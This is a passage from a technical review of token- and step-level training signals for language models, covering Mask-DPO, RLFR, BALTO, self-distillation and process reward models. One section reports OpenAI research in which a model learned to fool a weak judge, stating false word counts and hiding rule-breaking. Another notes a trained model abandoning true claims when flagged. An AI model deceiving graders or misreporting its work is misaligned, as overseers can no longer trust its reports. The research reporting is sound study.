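Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, applied sentence labels to DPO. Mask-DPO drops the sentences that ordinary DPO would push the wrong way, which are the false ones in the chosen response and the true ones in the rejected response:

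$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\sum_{i \in \mathrm{true}(y_w)} d(s_i) \;-\; \sum_{j \in \mathrm{false}(y_l)} d(s_j)\right]\right)$$

Here $d(s)$ is the log-ratio from the DPO loss, computed for sentence *s* alone. If the atmosphere answer is the rejected response, training acts directly only on sentence 4. If it is the chosen response, training makes sentences 1, 2, 3 and 5 more likely and leaves out sentence 4.

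Gu and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each of about 8,000 questions from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A separate model, ANAH-v2, labelled every sentence, and the answers with the highest and lowest shares of acceptable sentences formed a pair. The test used 177 questions on topics that did not appear in training:

| Training | Acceptable sentences (ANAH-v2) | Supported facts (FActScore) |
|---|---|---|
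| None | 49.19% | 19.43% |
| DPO without the mask | 68.44% | 23.43% |
| Mask-DPO | 77.53% | 25.56% |

Ordinary DPO on the same kind of data produced about two-thirds of the improvement on both measures, and the mask added the rest. The labels also mattered. TDPO, which uses no sentence labels, reached 70.95% on the ANAH-v2 measure. SePO, which selects tokens with an oracle model, reached only 58.45%, possibly because the oracle had no training on this task.

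The ANAH-v2 scores probably overstate the gain, since ANAH-v2 had labelled the training data. It also counts a sentence with no factual content as acceptable, so a vaguer answer can score higher. By FActScore, which breaks a response into individual facts and checks each one, the policy's correct facts per answer barely changed, from 5.95 before training to 5.90 after, while incorrect facts fell from 21.29 to 18.59.

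### Did the biographies improve because they said less?

For a test further from the training data, Gu and colleagues had the policy write 183 biographies. Its FActScore rose from 30.29% to 39.39%, nearly matching the 70-billion-parameter model from the same family. The counts show that the two models reached similar scores in different ways:

| Model | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts per biography | Score |
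|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 16.83 | 31.57 | 30.29% |
| The same model after FactTune | 15.93 | 23.97 | 37.97% |
| The same model after Mask-DPO | 12.16 | 15.24 | 39.39% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 23.58 | 31.59 | 40.47% |

The larger model made as many errors as the original small one but stated seven more correct facts. Mask-DPO reduced the total number of facts by 43% and the number of correct facts by more than a quarter.

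The omissions were still somewhat selective. The biographies contained 21 fewer facts on average. Removing 21 at random would have eliminated about 7.3 correct ones, but only 4.7 were lost. The policy may have learned to leave out claims in which it had low confidence, which would be a useful disposition. It may also have learned to write shorter biographies, which tend to keep the best-known facts. Comparing biographies of equal length, or asking for a fixed number of facts, would help distinguish these explanations.

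This test also can't show that the mask helped on biographies, because Gu and colleagues tested the unmasked version only on questions like those in training. The nearest comparison is FactTune, which applies DPO to whole responses and scored only 1.4 points lower than Mask-DPO while keeping more correct facts. But FactTune had an advantage, because its training pairs were built with FActScore, the tool that also graded the biographies, so this comparison can't show whether the mask helped either. Most of the improvement on biographies may come from training on factual preferences of any kind.

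Mask-DPO had mixed side effects on other tasks. The model's score fell from 52.7% to 47.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, but rose from 26.8% to 31.8% on GPQA. Two coding scores fell slightly.

### More topics, more questions and more distant topics

Gu and colleagues had three questions on each of 2,682 topics, so they could reduce the training data by dropping either topics or questions. The ANAH-v2 scores on unseen topics were:

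| Share of training questions | Fewer topics, three questions each | All topics, fewer questions each |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 65.0% | 69.0% |
| Two thirds | 71.6% | 73.0% |
| All | 77.5% | 77.5% |

With the same number of questions, covering more topics worked better, as expected from the shared-weight example. The advantage was modest, and even 894 topics raised the score by only about 16 points.

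They also tested whether the effect weakens as the test topics become less similar to the training topics. They measured similarity by comparing the model's internal representations of the topics, then trained one copy on the nearer half of the training topics and another on the farther half. The nearer half gave 73.4% and the farther half 68.9%, while two random halves differed by only half a point. The model had started at 49.2%, so the farther topics produced about four-fifths as much improvement as the nearer ones. With InternLM2-7B, the gap between the nearer and farther halves was 2.4 points, compared with 0.8 for random halves.

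So part of what the model learned depended on the topic, but most of it seems to have been general across questions of this type. Gu and colleagues suggest that the model contains a graph of topics and makes things up when it confuses neighbouring ones, so correcting it on one topic also improves its answers on neighbouring topics. A general tendency to make fewer or vaguer claims would explain the large shared part of the improvement equally well, but not why the closeness of topics mattered.

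Gu and colleagues also argue that training changed the model's knowledge and didn't just make good answers more frequent. They sampled up to 256 answers to each question and kept the best. The untrained model's best answers scored 81.0% and the trained model's 94.1%, so the gap never closed. But ANAH-v2 both picked and scored the best answers. A model that writes fewer checkable sentences could keep this advantage however many answers are sampled, so the result is weak evidence that training changed the model's knowledge.

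### Training a model only on its corrections

Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire separated these effects more carefully. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained Gemma-3-12B-IT to deal with its own false claims, using a method they call RLFR. The method works as follows:

1. The model writes a long factual answer.
2. Two probes, small classifiers that read the model's activations, find the factual claims and estimate the chance that each is false.
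3. For each claim that the probes flag, the model sees the passage in a separate context and chooses to maintain, retract or correct the claim. It then writes a short continuation that does so.
4. Two further probes, reading a frozen copy of the original model, score how well the continuation retracts or corrects the error. That score is the main part of the reward.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, supplied the labels for training the probes. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini to score every correction would have cost about 90 times as much as using the probes.

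The reward applied only to the continuations, which averaged about 180 tokens in training sequences of about 3,500. Because training never directly rewarded or penalized the original answer, any change in how the model writes such answers by default had to come from training on the corrections.

On 999 test prompts, the full system reduced false claims by 58%. This figure combines three effects, which the number of false claims per answer makes visible:

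| Condition | False claims per answer | Contribution to the 58% |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model, writing by itself | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Trained model, with corrections inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35 points |
| The same, counting claims it fixed or withdrew as resolved | 7.4 | 13 points |

The 35 points come from in-context carry-over. After each flagged claim, the system inserted the model's correction into the answer, and the model then made fewer false claims in the text that followed. This effect requires the probes to keep running, but most of it doesn't require training. When the original, untrained model's own corrections were inserted into its answers, false claims fell from 17.5 to 13.0, or about 26%.

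Carry-over can also do harm. In one answer about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model wrongly stated that it had never heard of the case. It then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had just written. About 3% of answers broke down like this.

Training directly rewarded the 13 points. Someone running the trained weights alone would get only the remaining 10, so only those 10 could be a new disposition.

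### Is the 10% a real change in default writing?

The trained model made almost as many checkable claims per answer as the original (63.4 versus 63.6), whereas Mask-DPO's policy made fewer claims in biographies. Inserting corrections reduced the number to about 59, so a small part of the 35-point effect may come from making fewer claims.

Prasad and colleagues also measured where the model's predictions had moved, using the average KL divergence per token between the original and trained models:

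| Whose answers | On supported claims | On unsupported claims | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model's | 0.0127 | 0.0166 | 31% |
| Trained model's | 0.0151 | 0.0187 | 24% |

The paper's main text gives a difference of 10–20%, lower than these figures from its appendix. Both sets of figures show that training changed predictions slightly more on false claims than on true ones, though the figures varied widely between answers. Prasad and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign of a targeted update. It could also arise because models tend to be less certain where they are wrong, and a small change in the weights shifts uncertain predictions more than confident ones. Comparing true and false claims on which the original model's predictions were equally uncertain would help distinguish the two explanations.

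Tests showed little sign of damage elsewhere. Scores on nine of ten standard benchmarks changed by a point or less, while the score on the tenth, a broad test of knowledge called MMLU, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. In a blind comparison of answers from the two models, Gemini chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time.

Learning to withdraw flagged claims was not enough to change how the model wrote by default. After 60 training steps, it correctly retracted about half of the false claims that the probes caught, up from 13%, but its default writing still contained 17.5 false claims per answer, the same as before. Most of the improvement in default writing came between steps 120 and 300, as the model also got better at supplying correct replacements.

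A control experiment supports the same conclusion. Prasad and colleagues fine-tuned the original model on the data that had trained the correction and retraction probes. The fine-tuned model handled flagged claims better than before, but its default writing didn't improve, which is close to a purely local fix. The comparison doesn't prove that the effects of reinforcement learning spread further than those of imitation, because the reinforcement-learning run processed over 30 times as many samples and the control was run only once.

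The default improvement is modest but probably real, since it appeared in all three runs. The test prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts and asked for the same kind of long, detailed answer, so it isn't clear whether the model also became more accurate in summaries, short replies or reports on its own work.

Training also taught the model an unwanted habit of giving way whenever the system flagged a claim, even if the claim was true. The probes sometimes wrongly flagged true claims, about one per answer. The original model maintained 29% to 43% of these, but the trained model maintained almost none, because maintaining a claim never earned a positive score. It would be worth testing whether this habit spreads to ordinary conversation, where the model might abandon true statements when a user wrongly objects.

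### Deciding what the unmarked words should receive

The reward for correct text can matter as much as the marks on errors. In *BALTO*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied answers based on documents in the prompt. A language model extracted factual claims from each answer, checked them against the documents, and marked only the words responsible for each error. In a financial report, for example, it might mark "11.4%" but not the rest of the sentence.

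Each of the $N^-$ erroneous tokens then gets an advantage of −1. Each of the $N^+$ tokens in supported claims gets $N^-/N^+$, and all other tokens get zero. If "carbon dioxide" is two tokens and the true claims in the atmosphere answer contain 20 tokens, each of those 20 gets +0.1. The advantages sum to zero, and every token in an answer without errors gets zero, so training does not encourage padding such an answer with safe facts.

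Li and colleagues varied this scheme on a set of financial questions. Faithfulness is the percentage of answers with no unsupported claims, and informativeness measures how well an answer preserves the information in the untrained model's answer:

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Faithfulness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6 | (reference) |
| BALTO | 92.5 | 57.9 |
| No reward for supported tokens | 78.2 | 36.1 |
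| Fixed reward of 1 for supported tokens | 49.6 | 77.4 |
| Penalty on the whole false claim | 82.4 | 46.8 |
| 20% of erroneous tokens left unmarked | 87.5 | 55.7 |
| 20% of supported tokens marked as erroneous | 76.5 | 43.4 |

The third row is the most relevant to local fixes. In that version, training acted directly only on the erroneous words, about 3% of a typical answer in a pilot study. Penalizing those words taught the policy to leave out a lot of correct, unpenalized material as well, and it lost more information than in any other version.

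Leaving some errors unmarked did much less harm than marking correct words as wrong. This is encouraging for developers who can't find every error. However, the unmarked errors were a random sample, so training still covered errors of every kind. A policy would have more difficulty learning to avoid a kind of error that annotators never notice.

BALTO reduced errors more than training with whole-response rewards did, on all three datasets and with both model sizes, but it also made responses less informative. Li and colleagues calculate an overall score by multiplying faithfulness by informativeness, with the untrained model's informativeness set at 100%. On two of the three datasets, the untrained 4-billion-parameter model scored higher overall than any trained version, including the one trained with BALTO.

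The main experiments used separate parts of the same dataset for training and testing. They show that the behaviour extends to new questions of a familiar kind, but they don't test whether a policy trained on financial reports becomes more faithful to, say, medical documents.

### From written criticism to word-level rewards

*Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests its models further from their training data, but measures only overall task performance. The researchers had GPT-4o criticize responses in writing and then list the good and bad phrases, and they trained a smaller model to do the same. During PPO, each token in a good phrase gets a reward of +1, each token in a bad phrase gets −1, and all other tokens get 0.

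The policies for code and general questions faced benchmarks from outside their training sets:

| Training data | Test | Before training | PPO with whole-response rewards | Text2Grad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming problems | Four other sets of programming problems, average | 61.1% | 62.5% | 66.1% |
| General chat prompts | AlpacaEval 2, open-ended requests | 22.6% | 32.4% | 34.7% |
| General chat prompts | ARC-Challenge, multiple-choice science | 80.5% | 82.7% | 84.4% |

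The gains extended beyond the training datasets, which rules out fixes tied to particular training examples. However, the programming tests only measured transfer within programming. ARC-Challenge is the most distant test because its format leaves little room for improvements in style, but Text2Grad outscored PPO there by only 1.7 points.

The quality of the marks made a large difference. When GPT-4o listed good and bad phrases without first reasoning about the response, the policy trained on those phrases averaged 59.2% on programming, below the untrained model. In a summarization experiment, labelling about 70% of tokens gave much worse results than labelling about 30%, because many of the extra labels fell on function words.

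On general chat prompts, the reward model also detected only 22% of the tokens that GPT-4o had marked as bad, yet the policy still improved. The policy may have generalized from the errors that the reward model detected. The positive marks may instead have produced most of the improvement, but Wang and colleagues didn't test this by training on the two kinds of mark separately.

### Rewarding only a closing confession

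OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) describes an even sharper separation between rewarded and unrewarded text. OpenAI trained a model to write a confession after its main answer, reporting whether it had followed its instructions. OpenAI rewarded the main answer for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, but rewarded the confession only for honesty.

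The rewards for the main answer and the confession don't affect each other, so a model that cheats and then admits it keeps whatever the answer earned and also gets the reward for confessing. If admitting a fault reduced the main reward, training would encourage the model to hide it. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's researchers comparing this arrangement to an "anonymous tip line".

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests confessions to uncover hidden AI misbehavior*, the model got better during training at fooling a weak judge with its main answer, while its confessions became more accurate. In one task that required sentences with particular numbers of words, the model put false word counts after its sentences, then admitted in its confession that it had missed the targets. Across OpenAI's stress tests, the model broke a rule and then hid it in only 4.4% of cases.

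These results show that a model can learn to be honest in one part of its output while becoming more deceptive in another. The confession reward may still have made the main answers more honest than they would otherwise have been, but any such effect was too weak to overcome the main answers' own reward, which pushed them towards deception. To measure the effect, researchers would need to train a second model with the same main reward but no confession training, then compare the two models' main answers.

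The difference in pressure may also help explain why Goodfire's model improved by default. Both experiments rewarded a model for dealing honestly with text it had already written. Goodfire's experiment applied no reward to the original answers, so even a weak effect from the corrections could show up in them. In OpenAI's, a similar effect would have had to compete with a reward for fooling the judge.

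## Correcting an agent at the turn where it went wrong

An agent is a language model that works through a task over many turns, calling tools and reading what they return. A coding agent can write hundreds of thousands of tokens before a test checks its work, so a single reward at the end carries little information about any one turn. Some developers now write a short hint for the turn that went wrong and train the model to act as it would have with the hint.

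### How self-distillation works

Self-distillation trains a student on a teacher's predictions, as other distillation does, but the two are the same model, and the teacher also reads some extra information, such as a hint, an error message or a worked solution. The method has four steps:

1. The model writes a response without the extra information.
2. Software adds the hint to a copy of the context, ahead of the response.
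3. The model reads its own response in that copy and outputs new next-token probabilities at each position. These are the teacher's predictions.
4. Training moves the probabilities that the model gives without the hint towards the teacher's.

A common loss adds up the KL divergence between the two at every position:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \bar\pi(\cdot \mid h, c, y_{<t})\right)$$

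Here *h* is the prompt and any earlier turns, *c* is the hint, *y* is the response, and $\bar\pi$ is the teacher, which is held fixed during each update. To correct a single turn, developers sum over only that turn's tokens.

At the start of sentence 4 in the atmosphere example, the model gave "carbon dioxide" 60%, "argon" 30% and everything else 10%. Suppose that with the hint "argon is more common than carbon dioxide" it gives them 5%, 90% and 5%. The divergence is then 1.23. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, show that reducing this loss is equivalent, on average, to policy-gradient training with a reward for each token of

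$$r_t = \log \frac{\bar\pi(y_t \mid h, c, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid h, y_{<t})}$$

which is +1.10 for "argon" and −2.48 for "carbon dioxide". A negative mark can shift probability to another mistake, whereas the teacher's probabilities also specify what should replace the marked words.

Self-distillation trains the student to make the teacher's predictions without the hint, which turns in-context carry-over into a change in the weights. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes this as a way to "compile away" the need for feedback. The student is therefore trained to work without the hint, but only in contexts like those it trained on.

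The method depends on the model making good use of the hint. In Shenfeld and colleagues' tool-use test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose the right tool call 42% of the time by itself and 100% of the time with a demonstration in its context. They read 50 of the reasoning traces it produced with the demonstration and found valid reasoning in all of them, which suggests that it wasn't just copying.

### Composer 2.5's targeted feedback

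Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, used self-distillation to train Composer 2.5, a coding model it released in May 2026. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of an agent that calls a tool it doesn't have. The agent gets a "Tool not found" error and carries on. Because it makes hundreds of tool calls, the error barely affects the final reward.

Cursor corrects the mistake by inserting a hint at that turn, which begins "Reminder: Available tools" and lists the tools. With the hint in its context, the model gives the wrong tool a lower probability and a valid replacement a higher one. Cursor then trains the model towards these probabilities for that turn only, while keeping the reward for the whole task. Cursor applied the method to behaviours ranging from coding style to how the model communicates.

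The missing-tool correction might only teach the model to stop calling that particular tool, which would be a mistake in sessions where the tool exists. It might instead teach the model to check which tools it has before calling any of them. The word "Reminder" suggests that the list of available tools was already somewhere in the context. If so, and if the tools varied between sessions, checking the list would be the most reliable way to match the teacher, so the general habit seems plausible.

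But the announcement includes no ablation (a comparison run without the technique), so it doesn't show how far any correction spread. Composer 2.5's benchmark scores can't show this either, because Cursor also used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2. TechTalks' *How Cursor’s Composer 2.5 uses self-distillation to beat the frontier LLMs* (2026) still gives the method much of the credit. Composer 2.5 came third on an independent index of coding agents, behind Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at their highest settings, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Cursor says existing benchmarks don't capture communication style well.

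### Correcting only the faulty turns

The closest published test of this idea comes from Yeo, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *HINT-SD*. After a failed attempt, the model reads the whole record, picks up to three turns that contributed to the failure, and writes feedback on each. Self-distillation then acts only on those turns. They trained a four-billion-parameter model and tested it on BFCL v3, which involves calling functions over several turns, and AppWorld, which involves tasks in simulated apps:

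| Training | Where the feedback applies | BFCL v3 | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 25.9% | 6.0% |
| GRPO | One reward for the whole attempt | 31.6% | 7.5% |
| SDPO | A hint for the whole failed attempt | 30.8% | 9.7% |
| OpenClaw-RL | Every turn | 28.3% | 7.7% |
| HINT-SD, single | First faulty turn | 36.3% | 16.5% |
| HINT-SD, multiple | Up to three faulty turns | 41.9% | 18.5% |

Correcting a few turns worked better than correcting all of them, and each training step took less than half as long as with OpenClaw-RL. Yeo and colleagues argue that distilling a whole failed attempt is unreliable because everything after the mistake follows from it. The teacher then has to predict the next token in a history it probably would not have produced.

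A second experiment, without any training, supports this. Yeo and colleagues gave the model the same feedback either at the start of a new attempt or just before the faulty action. On BFCL v3, feedback at the start raised success by 2.7 percentage points, and feedback just before the faulty action raised it by 8.7. The model is therefore a better teacher when it receives the feedback just before the faulty action.

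The main comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of where feedback is applied, because the content of the hints also differs. OpenClaw-RL bases its feedback only on the immediate result of each action, whereas HINT-SD uses the whole attempt. The test tasks came from the same two benchmarks as the training tasks, so the results show only that correcting particular turns helped with new tasks of a familiar kind. Avoiding one early mistake also gives an agent a better history to continue from, so its success rate can rise without better judgment at every later turn.

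A more informative hint can make the trained model worse. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) found that showing the teacher a complete successful attempt could push the model below its starting performance, because the teacher favoured copying the demonstration over making the right decision at the current turn. Compressing the later events into a short hint for each turn moved the training signal towards that decision. *AHEAD* (2026) also varies the hint by turn, giving the teacher the environment's response at every step and a written correction only where the agent made an error.

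### Which tokens a hint changes

Even within one turn, a hint changes some predictions much more than others. He, Kaur and colleagues (2026) used a simple hint in *Self-Distillation Zero*, giving the teacher the student's whole answer followed by a phrase indicating whether it was right or wrong. They first fine-tuned the model on its own successful revisions so that it could use this information, then distilled the resulting reviser's predictions into the model that writes first answers.

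Most of the divergence in wrong answers fell on a small share of tokens, while in correct answers it was spread much more evenly. He and colleagues illustrate this with one wrong solution, in which the teacher lowered the probability of a faulty symmetry argument and raised the probability of a better approach using coordinates. One example can't show how often the affected tokens are the actual mistakes.

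Fine-tuning on revisions raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average on eight maths and coding benchmarks from 49.8% to 57.6%. Adding self-distillation, which completes the method, raised it to 60.3% and roughly halved the length of the answers. Self-distillation without the revision training produced only marginal gains.

In *RLCSD*, Pan, Tao and colleagues (2026) measured how a hint affects different kinds of tokens. They gave the teacher a correct worked solution to a maths problem as the hint, then compared task tokens (numbers, operators and mathematical symbols) with style tokens (formatting and words such as "Wait" and "Therefore"). The log-probabilities of style tokens changed about three times as much as those of task tokens, with an average absolute change of 0.263 compared with 0.083.

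These findings are compatible, because a signal can be concentrated on a few tokens that are mostly the wrong kind. A teacher that has been given the solution doesn't need to hesitate or try alternatives, so it favours shorter, more confident text. Pan and colleagues call the result "privilege-induced style drift". In their maths experiments, models trained by four earlier self-distillation methods wrote progressively shorter answers, and two of the four also became unstable.

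Nobody intended to teach this disposition. The hints were about particular maths problems, but the model learned to deliberate less on all of them. It is also slightly misleading to call tokens like "Wait" "style", because they can introduce a useful check. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) traces failures of self-distillation to the suppression of tokens at which reasoning could branch. Similarly, He and colleagues found that a related method made a model worse at competition maths when it trained with extended reasoning turned on.

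### Cancelling the style with a wrong hint

Pan and colleagues' remedy is to compare a correct solution with several incorrect ones, which they take from the model's own failed attempts. They present each in the same template, labelled as correct, and compute

$$e_t = \log \bar\pi(y_t \mid x, c^+, y_{<t}) - \log \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar\pi(y_t \mid x, c^-_k, y_{<t})$$

where $c^+$ is the correct solution and $c^-_k$ are the *K* incorrect ones. Suppose the model gives "Wait" a probability of 20% without a hint and 5% after reading any solution, right or wrong. An ordinary hint scores it at log(0.05/0.20) = −1.39, but the contrast scores it at zero. If "argon" has a probability of 90% after a correct solution and 10% after the incorrect ones, its contrastive score is 2.20.

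RLCSD limits the size of these scores and adds the stronger ones to the usual advantage from the final answer. It adjusts about 20% to 30% of tokens, and an adjustment can shrink a token's advantage to zero but can't reverse its sign. With Qwen3-4B, average maths accuracy was 74.8% when the hint was the correct solution alone and 78.4% with the contrast. GRPO reached 77.0%, so most of the contrast's gain was recovering accuracy that the correct solution alone had lost. Across four models, RLCSD beat GRPO in maths by 0.1 to 1.4 points.

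### Do the scores measure value?

A teacher's preference for a token isn't the same as the chance of success after writing it. A hinted teacher may favour a clever step that the student, working alone, couldn't complete. Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, explain when the two would agree. Let *v* be a token and *s* the text before it. Then

$$\log \frac{P(v \mid s, \text{success})}{P(v \mid s, \text{failure})} = \operatorname{logit} P(\text{success} \mid s, v) - \operatorname{logit} P(\text{success} \mid s)$$

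where logit *p* is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If a token raises the chance of success from 50% to 80%, its score is log 4, or 1.39. The left side resembles a contrast between a good hint and a bad one. But the identity needs the probabilities of tokens in the model's own successful and failed attempts, and a model that has read a helpful explanation may not reproduce them.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this with gpt-oss-20b on AIME 2025. For each solution the model wrote, a separate model wrote a helpful explanation and a plausible but wrong one. They averaged the contrastive scores over the solution's tokens and measured how often a correct solution scored higher than an incorrect one. This probability, the AUC, was 0.505, where 0.5 is chance. Using explanations based on a different solution to the same problem didn't reliably help.

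A separate model given the same inputs picked the better solution about 94% of the time. The information needed to judge the solutions was therefore available, but the token probabilities didn't reflect it.

Training with token scores gave equally poor results. With a reward for the final answer alone, the model reached 64.2% on AIME 2025. Five variants that added token scores to that reward reached between 24.2% and 33.9%. The variants produced complete final answers more often than the model trained without token scores, so unfinished answers don't explain the gap. In a separate analysis, the 10% of tokens where the model was most uncertain accounted for 57% to 71% of the total size of the token adjustments.

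Nguyen and colleagues argue that if scores fail to separate whole solutions, they must also fail at the level of tokens. That is a little too strong, because a score could rank the options correctly at every position but exaggerate the differences at some of them, which could distort the average. The training results are better evidence that these scores were harmful.

### Why some versions work

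The same paper reports a success with SDPO in which the teacher's only hint was the correct answer. Training on biology questions raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on new questions from 31.5% to 58.3% without extended reasoning, and the scores separated right from wrong solutions with an AUC of 0.924. Because the teacher knew the answer, much of that separation may come from the few tokens that state it, so the high AUC doesn't necessarily mean that the reasoning received accurate credit.

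The biology result also lacks a comparison with outcome rewards. *Function-Space Temporal Self-Distillation for Policy Optimization* (Das, Bhattacharya and Verma, 2026) includes one for the same model, also on biology questions from SciKnowEval. After five hours of training, GRPO reached 59.9% and SDPO 56.8%, but SDPO scored higher on average across five science and tool-use tasks.

| Study and task | Model | Hint | How training uses the teacher | Result | Comparison |
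|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeo and colleagues, function calls | Qwen3-4B | Feedback on faulty turns | As the target, on those turns only | 41.9% | 31.6% (GRPO) |
| Pan and colleagues, maths | Qwen3-4B | Right and wrong solutions | To adjust the outcome advantage without reversing it | 78.4% | 77.0% (GRPO) |
| Nguyen and colleagues, maths | gpt-oss-20b | Right and wrong explanations | Added to the outcome advantage | 24.2–33.9% | 64.2% (outcome only) |
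| Nguyen and colleagues, biology | Qwen3-8B | The correct answer | As the target, on every token | 58.3% | 31.5% (untrained) |
| Das and colleagues, SDPO on five tasks | Qwen3-8B | Feedback or a successful attempt | As the target, on every token | 72.0% | 70.4% (GRPO) |

Both maths experiments contrast good hints with bad ones, so the contrast alone can't explain why one helped and the other did so much damage. Pan and colleagues used the same template for both kinds of solution. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, the helpful explanations hid some of the numbers and often gave formatting advice, while the wrong ones stated their numbers outright, so the contrast could reflect differences in presentation as well as in mathematics.

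The scores also entered training differently. Suppose seven of eight solutions to a problem are correct. Under Nguyen and colleagues' formula, each correct solution has an advantage of 1 − 6/7, or 0.14. A token adjustment of −0.5 would make that advantage negative, so training would discourage that token even though the solution is correct. RLCSD prevents this. The models differed as well, and no experiment varied these factors one at a time.

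*VASPO* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the gap between preference and value by giving the worked solution to PPO's value network as well as to the teacher. The value network learns to predict whether the student will succeed without a hint, and its predictions determine each token's advantage. The teacher can only raise or lower some of the positive advantages, by at most 20%. This method improved average maths accuracy over PPO by 2.6 points with one model and 1.8 with another, while training on the teacher's predictions alone made both models worse.

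The source of the hint can matter as much as the loss. Das and colleagues compared hints for their method, which combines self-distillation with replaying the model's earlier predictions. The method averaged 59.0% on biology and tool use when the hints were only the model's own successful attempts, and 40.5% when they were only reference solutions. They attribute the difference to the model's own attempts being closer to what it would normally write.

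### New tasks and old abilities

Researchers have more often tested whether self-distilled models forget than whether corrections spread to other cases. Shenfeld and colleagues taught one model three skills in turn, and it kept the earlier skills as it learned the later ones. With ordinary fine-tuning on the same demonstrations, performance on each skill dropped once training on the next began. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), which introduced SDPO, also reports that SDPO balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO did.

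The largest comparison, *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (Zuin, Huet and colleagues, 2026), supports a more qualified answer. It covered 1,200 training runs with two models and five tasks, and measured forgetting on five general benchmarks. Most self-distillation settings caused less forgetting than fine-tuning that had learned the task equally well. But fine-tuning still reached the highest accuracy on most tasks, though it lowered scores on the general benchmarks by 3 to 21 points.

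Zuin and colleagues also found a weakness in correcting a model on text it wrote itself. Two of their tasks conflicted with what the model already did, for example by requiring arithmetic in base 9. On these tasks, training on the hinted teacher's text raised accuracy by a median of 8 points more than training on the student's own text. The student's attempts stayed close to its existing behaviour, so they rarely reached the points where the new behaviour was needed. This could limit turn-by-turn correction when an agent almost never attempts the desired behaviour.

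Changing which model wrote the training text had almost no effect on forgetting in those runs. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning* (2026), which studied distillation from a stronger teacher, also found that the learning rate determined how much the model forgot. Both results count against the common explanation that self-distillation preserves old abilities because the model trains on its own text.

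Checking whether a model keeps its old abilities tests for side effects, but a model that learned only a local fix would pass too. The clearest evidence of wider learning comes from logic puzzles in which each character either always lies or always tells the truth. Pan and colleagues trained four models on puzzles with four to eight characters. RLCSD beat GRPO by 1.4 to 4.4 points on new puzzles of those sizes, and by 4.0 to 8.3 points on puzzles with nine to eleven characters. Each average for the larger puzzles covers only 300 questions, but the lead was larger on those puzzles for all four models. So what the models learned from the token scores extended beyond the training puzzles, though only to harder versions of the same task.

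There is also evidence that feedback can spread something other than the content of the hint. Nguyen and colleagues describe an experiment by Ichihara and colleagues in which the teacher read a worked solution to a different problem. Much of the gain from self-distillation remained, even when that solution contained deliberate errors. Since the hint couldn't correct the student's particular mistake, the student must have learned something general, such as a way of setting out its work. Cursor could run a similar check by giving the teacher an irrelevant reminder at the turn with the missing tool. If invalid tool calls fell just as much, the model would not have been learning from the list of tools.

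## Rewarding each step of a chain of reasoning

Self-distillation takes its token scores from the policy itself, but developers can also train a separate model, called a process reward model (PRM), to grade each step of the reasoning. Most work on PRMs is on mathematics, where solutions divide naturally into lines and a program can check the final answer. If step rewards teach careful reasoning in general, the reasoning itself should improve, including on problems unlike those in training, but researchers have mostly measured final answers.

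### What a PRM reads and what it learns from

A PRM reads a problem and a step-by-step solution, and outputs a score after each step. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained a language model to predict one token after each step, indicating whether the step was correct. They scored a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct, so one doubtful step gives the whole solution a low score. For example, a solution with steps at 0.98, 0.20 and 0.95 scores 0.19.

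Human annotators are one of the three main sources of labels for training a PRM. Lightman and colleagues collected 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. Annotators marked each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were valid but unhelpful.

Software can also estimate each step's label from how often continuations sampled after it succeed, as VinePPO does during training. *LeanPRM* (2026) names Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM as methods that label steps this way.

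The third source is the final outcome alone. *FreePRM* (2025) marks every step right if the final answer is right and every step wrong otherwise, and gives its PRM an extra "buffer" option for doubtful cases. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) uses a less crude method, the implicit PRM. It trains a model so that its log-ratio to a reference model predicts whether the whole solution is correct. As with DPO, that ratio splits into token scores, and a step's score is the sum of its token scores. Adding step labels from Math-Shepherd did not improve results further.

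*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes PRIME, a method that uses an implicit process reward model (PRM) in reinforcement learning. PRIME retrains the PRM on the policy's latest solutions and their outcomes, then combines the PRM's token scores with the outcome reward.

The source of a PRM's labels seems to matter little for choosing among answers. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026), a range of PRMs each picked one of eight solutions to maths problems. They averaged between 60.0% and 60.8%, whether their labels came from people, continuations or outcomes. A PRM trained without correctness labels, using a language model's own probabilities for "correct" and "incorrect" markers, scored in the same range. Perfect choices would have scored 69.1%. The PRMs had different starting models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the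 effect of the labels.

### A valid step can make success less likely

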